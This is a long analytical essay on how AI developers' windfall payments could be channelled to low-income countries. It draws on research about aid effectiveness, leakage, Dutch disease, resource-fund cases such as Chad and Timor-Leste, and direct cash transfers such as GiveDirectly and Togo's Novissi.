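
Economists have tried to find out whether aid does more good in well-run countries. Burnside and Dollar (2004), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, summarise the best-known attempt, which they had published four years earlier. They used data on 51 countries in six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993. In simplified form, their main equation was:

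growth = other factors + β₁ × aid + β₂ × (aid × policy)

Burnside and Dollar found that aid helped growth where policy was good and did little where it was bad. They measured aid as a share of the recipient's GDP, and policy as an index of inflation, the government's budget balance and openness to trade. In their model, one more percentage point of aid changes growth by β₁ + β₂ × policy, where β₁ and β₂ are estimated coefficients. The finding gave donors a reason to concentrate their money on well-run countries.

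Burnside and Dollar's finding that aid raises growth under good policy disappeared when Easterly, Levine and Roodman, in *New Data, New Doubts*, extended the data to 1997 and filled gaps in the earlier years. A later article with the same title as Burnside and Dollar's, *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, reports that newer data for the original countries and years are enough to overturn the finding. Data for 1962 to 2013 weakly support the idea that aid works under good policy, but after 1990 aid sometimes seems to reduce growth whatever the policy.

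Results that change this much with the sample are a poor guide to where an AI developer should send its money. Aid's effect on growth is hard to measure partly because donors often give more to countries already in trouble, which makes aid look harmful. Total aid also includes both emergency food, which may not affect growth, and schools, which may take twenty years to affect it. A programme that prevents malaria deaths can succeed without changing growth.

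A national policy index has not reliably predicted the effect of aid on growth, but a competent ministry may still spend money better than a disorganised one. A donor should therefore judge the particular programme and ministry rather than exclude a whole country because of its score.

### How quickly returns diminish

Other economists have looked for the point at which a country receives too much aid. They usually add the square of aid to the equation:

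growth = other factors + b × aid − c × aid²

If b and c are both positive, each additional point of aid adds less to growth than the one before. Additional aid stops raising growth when aid reaches b ÷ 2c, although growth remains higher than it would be without any aid until aid reaches b ÷ c. As a hypothetical example, if b is 0.3 and c is 0.01, with aid in percent of GDP, growth peaks when aid reaches 15 percent. One more point of aid would add about 0.16 points to yearly growth in a country at 7 percent, and about 0.06 points in a country at 12 percent.

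Estimates of the level at which aid's effect on growth peaks vary widely. In 2004, Clemens, Radelet and Bhavnani counted only aid that could plausibly affect growth within four years, such as roads and support for farming, and put the peak at about 8 or 9 percent of GDP. Studies that count all aid have put it between about 15 percent and more than 40 percent. Few countries receive more than 20 percent of GDP in aid, and many of those are very small or recovering from war, so a few unusual cases can change the estimate substantially.

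Diminishing returns are more plausible than any particular threshold. A government normally funds its best projects first, and its trained staff can supervise only so many at once. A tenth of the windfall payment would raise outside money from 7 to about 22 percent of output, which is above several estimates of the point where its benefits peak. That is a good reason to spread the spending over time, but not to reduce the gift.

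### How much leaks into private accounts

A government can also lose money because powerful people take it. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for signs of this by comparing the timing of World Bank payments with confidential data on foreign bank accounts from 1990 to 2010. Their main sample was the 22 countries most dependent on World Bank aid, each of which received more than 2 percent of GDP a year from the Bank.

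In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1 percent of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and Luxembourg rose by 3.4 percent. Their deposits in financial centres with less secrecy, such as Germany and France, did not rise. Deposits in the havens averaged 2.2 percent of GDP, so the increase was worth about 0.075 percent of GDP, or 7.5 cents for each dollar of aid.

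The result remained when Andersen and colleagues left out wars and financial crises, which could explain the timing by bringing in aid while driving private money out. Deposits also did not start to rise before the aid arrived. The increase was smaller when local contractors did more of the work, which is evidence against another explanation, that honest local contractors moved their earnings abroad. The increase was larger in more corrupt countries and for projects that the World Bank later judged unsatisfactory, but most of these differences were too uncertain to rule out chance. The data do not identify the account holders.

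Leakage rose with dependence on aid. Among 46 countries that received more than 1 percent of GDP from the World Bank, it was about 4 percent, which Andersen and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Among the seven that received more than 3 percent, it was about 15 percent. An earlier study found that 15 percent of oil income leaked in countries with weak political institutions. Andersen and colleagues suggest that donors' monitoring explains why aid usually leaks less than oil money.

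These figures leave out money spent on houses and luxury goods or hidden behind shell companies, so total theft was probably higher. Still, a leakage rate of 7.5 percent is too low to justify refusing all payments to governments. An AI developer that monitored its payments less closely than the World Bank does would probably lose more.

### Exchange rates and exporting industries

Honest spending can hurt exporters too. A government that receives dollars usually sells them to its central bank for local currency, then pays builders, teachers and nurses. If these workers are scarce, their wages rise. A shirt factory must then pay more to keep its staff, but the world price of shirts has not changed, so the factory becomes less profitable. Workers spend their higher wages on rent and other local services, which pushes up those prices as well. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the effect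 of natural gas on industry in the Netherlands.

The outcome also depends on what the central bank does with the dollars. If it sells them, the country can import more, but the currency tends to strengthen and exporters lose sales. If it keeps them, the currency need not strengthen, but the country gets no additional imports and the government's extra spending can still cause inflation.

Rajan and Subramanian (2009), in *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth*, tested whether aid has this effect. They compared 28 manufacturing industries in 32 countries in the 1980s and 15 countries in the 1990s. Making the comparison within each country removes the effect of anything that holds back all of a country's factories equally, such as a civil war or bad roads. If aid harms exporters, industries that typically export a lot should lag furthest behind other industries in the countries that receive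 the most aid.

When a country received an additional 1 percent of GDP in aid, its more export-oriented industries grew about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than its other industries. The gap was about 1 percentage point for textiles, clothing, leather and footwear, the industries in which many poor countries first became competitive. These effects are large, given that the median industry grew by only 1.7 percent a year in the 1980s.

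To check whether exchange rates were responsible, Rajan and Subramanian calculated how far each country's prices were above the level typical of countries with similar incomes. Countries that received more aid tended to have higher prices, and exporting industries tended to grow more slowly where prices were higher. Once they took prices into account, aid explained much less of the difference in growth.

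At this rate, a payment of 0.6 percent of GDP would slow exporters' growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year relative to other industries. A payment of 15 percent would slow it by more than 7 points, but the estimate may not apply to such a large sum because the average country in the 1980s sample received only 5.3 percent.

A blog post, *Aid, income and dutch disease*, argues that this effect is very unlikely to make aid harmful overall. The comparison between industries doesn't show whether exporters shrank or other industries grew faster. In *Arvind Subramanian replies to his (and our) critics*, Subramanian accepts that one could read the results as a "celebration" of what aid did for other industries, but he thinks no other sector matches exports as a source of long-term growth. Writing for the Center for Global Development, David Roodman illustrates the same worry by asking whether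 Japan would be as rich today if it had found oil in 1950 and given up manufacturing.

A government can reduce the harm through what it spends the money on. Buying imported medicines or solar panels doesn't use up scarce local labour, and training more nurses eventually relieves the shortage. A payment that goes straight back to an AI developer for computing services also hardly affects the exchange rate, but only because the money never enters the local economy.

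### Chad's pipeline law

No country has received an AI windfall, so the closest comparison is sudden income from oil or minerals. The comparison is imperfect because a government owns its oil revenue and no donor can withhold it.

Chad was one of the world's poorest countries when it began pumping oil through a pipeline to the coast of Cameroon in 2003. The World Bank had helped to finance the project, and Chad had passed a law in 1999 to control how it spent the revenue. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), the law divided the royalties and dividends as follows:

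- 10 percent went into a savings fund for future generations.
- 5 percent of royalties went to the region that produced the oil.
- About 85 percent of the remainder went to agreed priority sectors.

The oil companies paid into an account in London, and a committee that included members of civil society reviewed the spending plans. The Bank also paid for training. But in May 2004, two months before Chad received its first revenue, an independent advisory group found that the country could not yet manage the money properly, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Chad Cameroon pipeline corruption and double standards* (2004).

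On 29 December 2005, the government rewrote the law without the Bank's agreement. It abolished the savings fund and, as GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reports, added arms purchases to the list of priorities. The Bank stopped its payments to Chad and froze withdrawals from the London account. Under a new deal in July 2006, the government promised 70 percent of its whole budget to priority sectors, then missed that target by a wide margin. In 2008, the Bank persuaded Chad to repay $65.7 million and withdrew from the oil programme.

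By then the Bank had little power over the government. Chad's yearly revenue had grown from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion, so it could repay the Bank with about 12 days' income. The government spent much of the new money badly. Construction cost far more than normal for the region, and some new facilities could not open because nobody had budgeted for their running costs. By 2007, Chad's governance had worsened on every major indicator, while governance in Africa as a whole had improved slightly.

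The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group mainly blames the government's lack of commitment, while the government blames the rebellion it was fighting. The evaluators also criticise the Bank's design, because parts of the programme "assumed the existence of the very capacity they aimed to build" and the focus on fixed percentages distracted everyone from what the money bought. They still think priority sectors received more than they would have without the Bank. Roads and access to water improved, and the producing region spent its small share comparatively well.

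Chad's experience shows a problem with irrevocable gifts. A developer that has given its shares away cannot enforce conditions by threatening to take them back, but a recipient cannot plan around shares that the developer might reclaim. An independent trustee could avoid both problems by delaying payments after proven theft and keeping the money for the same country, so that the developer would gain nothing by alleging a breach.

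### The savings of Timor-Leste and Nauru

Timor-Leste, a country of 1.4 million people in Southeast Asia, made its rules before most of its oil and gas money arrived. Under a 2005 law, all petroleum revenue goes into a fund that the central bank invests abroad. The government may normally withdraw only the "estimated sustainable income" each year:

sustainable income = 3% × (fund balance + present value of expected petroleum revenue)

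With $18 billion in Timor-Leste's fund and no new revenue, the annual withdrawal limit is about $540 million, but Parliament may approve more if it agrees that this serves the country's long-term interests. *The Resource Curse in Timor-Leste* (Scheiner, 2026) finds that withdrawals have exceeded the limit in every year except 2013, when the government still had unspent money from the year before. Between 2010 and 2015, the government withdrew 54 percent more than the limit. It gave a formal justification each time, but never explained why every year was exceptional.

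The gap has since widened. In 2024, spending exceeded domestic revenue, grants and sustainable income combined by 45 percent of non-oil GDP, or about $880 million, according to the IMF's *Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025). Oil and gas production ended the following year. Without reform, the IMF (2026) expects the fund to run out in the late 2030s, and the Government of Timor-Leste's *Budget Strategy Statement for FY 2026* (2025) warns that this could happen by 2035. The World Bank (2025) recommends a gradual return to the 3 percent rule.

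Even so, the fund has done much better than Chad's. It held $18.31 billion in March 2026, according to Lusa (2026), or about $13,000 per person. The central bank and its advisers also helped stop a fictitious company from obtaining $1.2 billion. The authorities have been less careful with the state oil company, which borrowed $650 million from the fund in 2019 to buy into an undeveloped gas field. The company's auditors later told it to value that stake at zero.

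Scheiner judges that the savings have changed little for the rural majority. The government spent heavily on power plants whose imported fuel costs more than $100 million a year. A fund can delay spending until a government is ready, but someone still has to choose good projects.

Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, had a weaker rule. After independence in 1968, it took over its phosphate mines and put part of the income into a trust meant to support the islanders once the phosphate ran out. The trust was worth more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990. It invested heavily in foreign property, and Nauru's governments borrowed against its assets to keep spending as mining declined. By 2004, creditors had taken control of its best-known building, an office tower in Melbourne, and little of the trust's money remained.

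Nauru's rule required the government to save but did not prevent it from borrowing against the savings. In 2015, Nauru set up a new trust with money from its own budget and from donors, who share control. The trust allows no withdrawals until the 2030s. An AI fund for a low-income country would need both a limit on withdrawals and a ban on pledging its assets as collateral.

### Norway's payments to Guyana

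In 2009, Norway promised Guyana up to $250 million by 2015 for protecting its rainforest. Guyana was poor but not classified as a low-income country. Each year, Norway compared Guyana's deforestation rate with a reference rate of 0.275 percent, halfway between Guyana's very low rate and the average for developing countries. It converted the difference into avoided carbon emissions, valued at $5 a tonne. Later terms reduced the payment if deforestation passed about 0.056 percent a year and stopped it at 0.1 percent.

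Norway's payment for the first two years of its agreement with Guyana, about $70 million, went into a fund that the World Bank held as trustee. Guyana could spend the money only on projects that the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank or a UN agency approved and supervised under its own rules. Several years into the agreement, most of the money had still not reached projects, and Guyana's president had publicly criticised the delays.

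Norway had paid and Guyana's forest was still standing, so neither country caused the delay. The intermediaries' checks had a purpose, since some projects affected Indigenous communities' land, but the agencies could have agreed on one set of rules before the first payment arrived. Developers that pledge money through intermediaries should give them deadlines and publish how long each approval takes.

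Deforestation in Guyana rose after the agreement began, but Norway still paid under the formula because the reference rate was an average far above Guyana's past rate. This may be fair to a country that had looked after its forest, but staying below that average is weak evidence that the payments changed anything.

### Low capacity as an excuse

Guyana's experience supports the common criticism that donors complain about low government capacity while using it up. An OECD survey counted more than 14,000 donor missions to 54 countries in 2007. That is about 260 per country, or one every working day, and officials had to prepare for many of them. Donors also hire away ministries' best accountants at higher salaries and set up separate offices to run their projects. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group concluded from Chad's experience that such special arrangements rarely succeed for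 long and tend to weaken the ordinary system further.

Unreliable payments do similar damage. A ministry cannot hire permanent nurses with money that may stop next year, as a lot of aid did in 2025. Homi Kharas, an economist at the Brookings Institution, estimated in 2008 that volatility reduced the value of aid by 15 to 20 percent. Donors cause this loss, which is at least twice the main leakage rate that Andersen and colleagues found.

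Donors' experts are not always reliable. In 2009, Norway recruited a tax adviser for Timor-Leste's finance ministry. He persuaded the ministry to pay millions of dollars to a law firm that did not exist, and an American court later sent him to prison. Scheiner recounts that the adviser's mistakes also led the country to overtax oil companies, and that it later had to return more than $250 million.

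None of this explains Chad, where the government abandoned its promises while spending its own money. Low capacity can be a real obstacle, but a donor that cites it should be able to name what is missing, such as a procurement team or a working payroll, and offer to pay for it. If the donor only postpones the payment without setting a new date, the recipient has good reason to suspect an excuse.

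### Five ways of paying governments

The table compares the main remedies for low capacity.

| Remedy | How it works | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased payment | Payments rise over several years | A sudden increase in a donor's giving | People with urgent needs wait |
| Offshore saving fund | A trustee invests the money abroad and releases part each year | More money than the economy can take in | A government may override the rule or borrow against the fund |
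| Payment for results | The donor pays after someone verifies an outcome | Results that are easy to count | The recipient must pay first and has a reason to exaggerate |
| Budget support | The treasury receives the money and spends it under its usual rules | A government with reliable accounts | Money is harder to trace, and donors may stop suddenly |
| Institutions first | The donor pays for staff and systems before larger sums | A payment that is years away | It may take too long or never finish |

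Payment for results needs independent measurement. The vaccine alliance Gavi once paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating. In a 2008 paper in *The Lancet*, Lim and colleagues compared these reports with household surveys. Governments had reported 13.9 million additional children, but the survey-based estimate was 7.4 million. The programme may still have been worthwhile, but Gavi paid for many vaccinations that probably never happened. A low-income government may also lack the money to start a programme, so a donor should pay part of the cost in advance.

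Budget support does the most to strengthen a government's own systems, because officials plan, spend and account for the money as they do with tax revenue. But it depends heavily on donors' trust in the government. In 2016, donors suspended budget support to Mozambique after the government admitted to more than $1 billion in hidden loans. They had good reason, but schools and clinics that had nothing to do with the loans also lost funding. A trustee that moved the suspended money to other local programmes would have limited the harm.

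Delaying Chad's oil programme to build institutions first would not have saved it. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group points out that a short delay could not have produced a competent administration, and that the oil companies would soon have built the pipeline anyway. A windfall clause gives recipients much more time, because its large payments may be decades away. Before then, the 1 percent bracket could produce hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which developers could use to train auditors and procurement staff.

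The evaluators also suggest replacing rigid percentages with target ranges. A government that spent slightly outside the range would face a review, and a stronger response if the gap grew. This would have suited Chad better than a choice between ignoring a breach and freezing its account.

These remedies work better together. Suppose a tenth of the windfall payment were divided among low-income countries by population. A country of 20 million people with a $17 billion economy would receive about $2.5 billion in one year, or 15 percent of its output. A trustee could release $510 million to the government, equal to 3 percent of output, and invest the remaining $2 billion abroad in the country's name. The 3 percent limit could rise by one percentage point each year if auditors could trace the previous year's spending. Starting at 3 percent is a cautious guess, since the research on diminishing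 returns does not support a precise number.

Saving $2 billion abroad would protect the exchange rate and give ministries time to hire. It would also leave most of the gift in foreign bonds and shares while people in extreme poverty waited. The trustee could avoid some of that delay by sending part of the money to households, which can spend it without procurement staff.

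## Paying people directly

A donor that doubts a government's capacity can send money to individuals instead, because mobile money has made it practical to pay people who live far from any bank. A mobile-money account is tied to a phone number, and its owner can exchange the balance for cash with an agent, often a shopkeeper. More than 2 billion people use mobile money, according to GiveDirectly's *When crisis hits, emergency cash could arrive in days, not months* (2025).

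Direct payments still depend on the state, which issues identity cards, licenses phone companies and decides whether a foreign charity may work in the country.

### Four steps from donor to household

| Step | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | A recent survey, village visits, or satellite and phone data | Poor people miss out while better-off neighbours get paid |
| Identify them | An identity or voter card, and a phone number in the right name | One person registers twice, or someone without papers gets nothing |
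| Pay them | A phone, a signal, a way to charge the phone, and agents with enough cash | Agents run out of money or demand illegal fees |
| Handle complaints | A phone line or office independent of the staff who enrol people | A victim of theft has to report it to the thief |

The charity GiveDirectly makes the first step easier by paying whole villages. Understanding AI's *A great way to help poor people* describes how the charity's main programme worked in 2024. Staff looked for a rural village where most people lived in extreme poverty and mobile money was available. They explained the programme at community meetings, enrolled households door to door, and paid each one $1,100, roughly what a household in extreme poverty spends in a year. Paying everyone prevents resentment between neighbours, although some of the money goes to families who are less poor. According to GiveDirectly's *What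 happens to your donation?*, about 87 cents of each dollar given to the programme reaches recipients.

### What large payments did in rural Kenya

Giving a village a lot of cash at once might raise prices, which would hurt anyone who was not paid. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues tested this in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 households in western Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would take part, and every household in those villages with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received the money.

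The researchers also varied how much cash reached each area by picking two-thirds of the villages in some areas and one-third in others. Comparing these areas let them measure what happened to people who lived near recipients but got no cash.

About a year and a half later, recipients were consuming roughly 12 percent more than similar households elsewhere. Their neighbours who had received nothing were consuming about 13 percent more. Recipients had spent much of their money at local shops and on local workers, so other people's incomes rose too. Economists summarise this with a multiplier:

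local multiplier = increase in local output ÷ money transferred

Egger and colleagues estimate the multiplier at about 2.5, though imprecisely. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average, even though the payments at their peak exceeded 15 percent of the local economy. One likely reason is that shops and mills had time and equipment to spare, so they could serve more customers without charging more. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, also co-founded GiveDirectly, but the villages were chosen at random, which makes it hard for a researcher's hopes to bias the result.

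The evidence led the grantmaker GiveWell to raise its estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's cash to three or four times the earlier figure. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Scoping Grant for New Program Variations (March 2025)* attributes the change mainly to the gains of neighbouring households and to modelling countries other than Kenya. GiveWell still rarely treats plain cash as the best use of a dollar. It requires programmes that raise incomes to be at least six times as cost-effective as its original cash benchmark, and its *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) estimates that even new, improved versions of GiveDirectly's programme would reach only four to six times that benchmark.

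If a developer earned 5 percent of gross world product, a tenth of its windfall payment would be about as large, relative to the combined economies of low-income countries, as the Kenyan payments were relative to the local economy. But villages in Siaya County could buy goods from the rest of Kenya in the same currency, while a whole country has to buy from abroad. Payments to a whole country could therefore cause the exchange-rate effects that economists worry about with aid, even if village prices barely moved.

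### Why a long promise is worth more

Another Kenyan trial, by Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, compares different ways of paying similar sums. Starting in 2018, GiveDirectly paid adults in about 200 villages in one of three ways, while another 100 villages received nothing:

- about $22 a month for 12 years;
- about $22 a month for two years;
- roughly $500 at once.

After two years, adults in all three groups had received about the same amount. The main results so far, released in 2023, cover those two years. People who got a lump sum or were promised 12 years of payments started more businesses and earned more from them than people who got two years of payments. The two-year payments also improved most economic measures, but by less. Recipients did not work less overall, though many left wage jobs to work for themselves.

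At that point, the two monthly groups differed only in how long they expected the payments to continue. Someone who expects ten more years of payments can risk buying stock for a shop, because a bad month will not leave the family without food. Many long-term recipients also created lump sums by joining savings clubs, in which members pay in every month and take turns collecting the whole pot.

This is direct evidence for AI developers that committing to future payments adds value even before those payments arrive. A donor that pays monthly but reserves the right to stop would probably get results closer to those of the two-year group. A donor that cannot promise more than a couple of years of payments should give the money as a lump sum.

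How long the gains last is less certain. GiveDirectly says its review of randomised trials shows recipients earning and saving more up to 12 years later. In Uganda, however, Blattman, Fiala and Martinez found that young people given business grants earned much more than a comparison group after four years, but that the comparison group had caught up by the ninth year.

### Choosing recipients by phone in Togo

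Paying whole villages works when a charity can visit them. During the Covid-19 lockdown of April 2020, the government of Togo had no time for visits and no list of poor households, so it launched Novissi, a programme that paid people roughly $10 every two weeks through mobile money. Applicants dialled a number and answered a few questions, and the government checked them against a voter register it had updated in 2019. At first, Novissi paid people in and around the capital whose voter record listed an informal occupation.

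Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped the government extend Novissi to poor rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They first used satellite estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square of the country to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest districts. They then surveyed a sample of phone users about their living standards and trained a program to recognise how poorer people use their phones. The program scored every subscriber, and the poorest became eligible. GiveDirectly ran the expansion with the government, and eligible applicants received five monthly payments, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

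The budget covered 29 percent of people in the eligible areas. The table shows the share of the poorest 29 percent that each method would have reached, in the rural programme and in a simulated national one.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Novissi's original rule, informal workers | 22% | 24% |
| Poorest cantons first | 33% | 48% |
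| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 39% | 45% |
| Farm workers first | 41% | 52% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% |
| A formula based on a full household survey | No data | 63% |

Phone records identified the poorest people better than any other method Togo could use in rural areas, but they still missed more than half of them. Nationally, paying farm workers first would have worked slightly better than using phone records. That rule is also easier to explain to someone who has been refused, and it needs no private data. The original rule did worse than chance because it was meant to help people who had lost work in the lockdown, and they were often not the poorest.

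The rural figure of 47 percent is too high, because Aiken and colleagues calculated it from a survey of phone subscribers, and people without phones could not receive Novissi. If a quarter of the poorest people had no phone, for example, the true share would be about 35 percent, and lower still after counting people who never heard about the programme. The rural survey also measured poverty with a formula that explains only about 48 percent of the variation in what people consume.

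The program also needs regular retraining. When the phone data or the model was about 18 months old, the program's precision fell by 10 to 14 percent, erasing most of its advantage over choosing recipients by district. A dividend that ran for decades would need new surveys every year or so, and recipients would have time to learn which habits made them look poor.

A test in Afghanistan had similar results. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) compares how well phone records and household surveys identify families that a government programme had classed as ultra-poor. According to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), the phone method would correctly tell an ultra-poor household from another household 68 percent of the time. A count of the household's possessions would do so 73 percent of the time, and a measure of its consumption 71 percent. The phone method was therefore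 only slightly less accurate, and it avoided a costly survey.

Besides indicating poverty, phone records in Togo show the sender, recipient, amount and both parties' balances for each mobile-money payment, according to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024). A government that collects this information to help people could also use it to find out who supports an opposition party. A donor could insist that the phone company work out who is eligible and hand over only their phone numbers.

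### Theft in the Democratic Republic of Congo

In 2023, GiveDirectly disclosed that some of its staff, working with outsiders, had stolen about $900,000 from more than 1,700 poor households in South Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The losses averaged more than $500 per household. The thefts went on for about six months before the charity discovered them that January.

Recipients normally register their own SIM cards with a mobile-money agent, but GiveDirectly had let its staff do this for them because the area was remote and unsafe. Employees who controlled a recipient's SIM card could access the linked account and take the payment. The theft succeeded because GiveDirectly let the same staff identify recipients and handle their payments, jobs that different people should do.

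The loss was small compared with the total GiveDirectly has paid out, and a charity that publishes its failures will look worse than one that hides them. GiveDirectly now also publishes a yearly report on fraud, abuse and safety incidents. But the case shows that bypassing a ministry does not prevent corruption, and charities often have to relax their own checks in the places where donors most want to bypass the ministry.

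### When a government objects

Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, describes a different failure in *The Absorption Problem*. In its early years, the charity saw meetings with officials as a waste of recipients' money. Then, at a tense political moment in Uganda, a rumour spread that it was buying votes. Nobody in the government knew the charity well enough to defend it, and the authorities shut it down while it still had millions of dollars to give out. It took two years to recover. GiveDirectly now has staff who deal with the government in every country where it works, and Allardice says that opening in a new country takes one to two years, often with a minister's or president's approval.

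Governments can also tax the payments. In July 2018, Uganda imposed a 1 percent tax on mobile-money transactions, which it later cut to 0.5 percent of withdrawals. At the lower rate, a family withdrawing $1,100 would pay $5.50, which would hardly matter. But if billions of dollars passed through a country's phone networks, its government might raise the tax or spend less of its own money on the people receiving the cash.

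A government can easily stop the payments entirely. During the war of 2020 to 2022, Ethiopia cut off phone and banking services in the Tigray region for long periods, so mobile money could not reach people there. No foreign fund could pay people in North Korea without the government's agreement. Sanctions by rich countries also obstruct payments. After two earthquakes in Venezuela in 2026, GiveDirectly took 21 days to pay about 3,700 people, partly because sanctions left it few ways to send money.

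### Preparing for AI donations

In November 2026, GiveDirectly told the Associated Press that it had spent months identifying what would stop it from growing quickly. Recipients need a phone, which GiveDirectly sells them for about $15, usually deducting the price from the first payment. It has raised investment this year to build a supply chain for many more phones, according to the story carried by WFTV. Allardice said he felt "cautious optimism".

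The price of a phone is small compared with a payment of $1,100, but it would use up a $10 Novissi payment and half of the next. A fund that plans small regular payments should therefore give recipients free phones.

GiveDirectly wants to be able to deliver $5 billion a year by 2028. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank in Washington, reports that the charity spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. To reach $5 billion by 2028, it would have to grow about fiftyfold in four years.

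The charity grew quickly once before, from about $40 million a year to about $250 million in 2020, and Allardice writes that this "nearly broke us". Staff burned out, and the charity took risks that he would not take again. He adds that checking for fraud in $5 billion of payments needs a different system from the one that works for $250 million, and that it has to be in place before the money is sent.

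GiveDirectly nevertheless says on its donation page that it is currently limited by funding rather than readiness. Allardice was less confident in an interview with Dimagi, a company that makes software for health and aid workers. He said he was still concerned about GiveDirectly's ability to handle the money, and that it was ending complicated programmes to prepare. His account deserves more weight because the donation page is written for donors. Both can be true for now, because a charity can have room for another few hundred million dollars and still be unready for several billion.

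At $1,100 per household and 87 percent efficiency, $5 billion a year would pay about 4 million households. If each household has five members, GiveDirectly would need seven or eight years to make one payment to every household among the 150 million extremely poor people in the seven countries where it works. It could distribute all of the $3.7 billion that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would provide at 5 percent a year, but only about a twentieth of the $96 billion in the earlier windfall example.

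### A dividend for everyone

Yelizarova proposes a global dividend that would go well beyond charity. A fund would hold wealth from AI on behalf of humanity and make regular payments to individuals, who would have a legal claim to them. She suggests that society give AI companies exemptions from copyright law, so that they can train on public data, in exchange for a living income for everyone else.

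The dividend would begin in the poorest communities as a guaranteed minimum income, then rise and spread as the fund grew. Starting with fewer people would allow larger payments to each. The same imagined developer's full payment of $955 billion would give everyone on earth about $116 a year. If it were divided among people in low-income countries alone, each would get about $1,245, well above their present average output of $837.

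Ending extreme poverty would cost less than that. CGD estimates that continuous cash payments to the world's extremely poor people would cost roughly $500 billion a year, including $268 billion in countries where about half of them live. Brookings estimates that about $170 billion a year would cut extreme poverty from 12 percent of the population to 1 percent in 23 countries with about half the world's poor. The estimates may differ partly because they use different poverty lines. A firm that had just reached the windfall threshold would owe $10.6 billion, a small part of the cost under either estimate.

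The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, began work on an organisation to run such a fund. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund in which everyone born on earth would own a share, and lists what its designers still had to work out, including the legal structure, investment rules and payout formula. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. The Windfall Trust has since published essays, including Yelizarova's and Klinova's. By late 2026, the trust did not appear to have set up a fund or paid anyone.

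Trammell and Ho (2026) explain in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that owning shares might protect people better than a promise of cash. A basic income lasts only as long as the people who pay for it choose to continue, while shareholders can vote and collect dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho also consider a world in which rich owners keep giving simply because they expect each other to, and note that nobody proposes relying on this. The revocable pledges that AI developers and their founders have made come fairly close to that arrangement.

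They acknowledge the counterargument that rich countries have supported elderly and disabled people for generations without needing their labour. But those people are citizens, and many of them vote. A farmer in Malawi has no vote in the country where an AI developer pays its taxes, so the farmer needs a stronger legal claim than an American pensioner does.

Handing out shares also has risks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed money sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it taught people what their vouchers were worth, though some Czech investment funds that collected vouchers later cheated their investors. A fund would avoid hasty sales by holding the shares for people and paying them the income, but someone would need to oversee its managers.

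### Alaska and the Eastern Band of Cherokee

Alaska already pays its residents something like a dividend. It has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays every resident, typically between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the payments had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

The state can cut the dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that legislators must approve the dividend annually like other spending. Alaskans had no legal right to the money, even though they had received it every year since 1982.

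The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members a share of its casino income, between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year. Tribal law protects their claim to the money. A trust holds children's shares until they become adults, and many have to take a course in managing money before they are paid.

Researchers were already following a group of children in the area when the casino payments began. In a 2010 study, Akee and colleagues compared Cherokee children with neighbours who were not eligible. In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and a 22 percent lower chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17.

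These results are encouraging about how people use a dividend, but they are less useful for predicting its effects in a low-income country. The Cherokee children who stayed in school longer already had access to schools. Both communities also own the source of the money and elect the government that distributes it. Their experience supports Yelizarova's emphasis on legal rights, since Alaskans had the weaker legal claim and a governor could halve their dividend.

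### What cash cannot buy

A household can use a $1,100 payment to get to a hospital but not to hire a surgeon. Walker and colleagues (2025) returned to the Kenyan villages in the $1,000 experiment and found that the payments had cut deaths before the age of one by about 48 percent. The improvement was greatest among families who lived near a hospital with doctors. The cash let mothers use hospitals that were already built and staffed, and it would have saved fewer children without those hospitals.

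Roads and courts have the same problem. A road might be worth far more to a village than it costs, but no family gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would prefer that the others paid. Some cheaper services can also do more good per dollar than cash. CGD estimates that adding vaccines to countries' existing programmes is between one and ten times as cost-effective as cash, depending on the vaccine. Allardice responds that many of the best programmes can use only a limited amount of money. The Against Malaria Foundation, for instance, spends $100 million to $150 million a year on bed nets, and he puts its worldwide funding gap in the hundreds of millions rather than billions. A donor could therefore fill those gaps first and give the rest as cash.

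Successful trials can also mislead donors about much larger programmes. In Kenya, a charity that hired extra teachers on contract raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, a solid gain. When the government ran the same programme as part of a national experiment, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. As long as the money reaches recipients, cash should depend less on who runs the programme, because a dollar is worth the same whoever delivers it.

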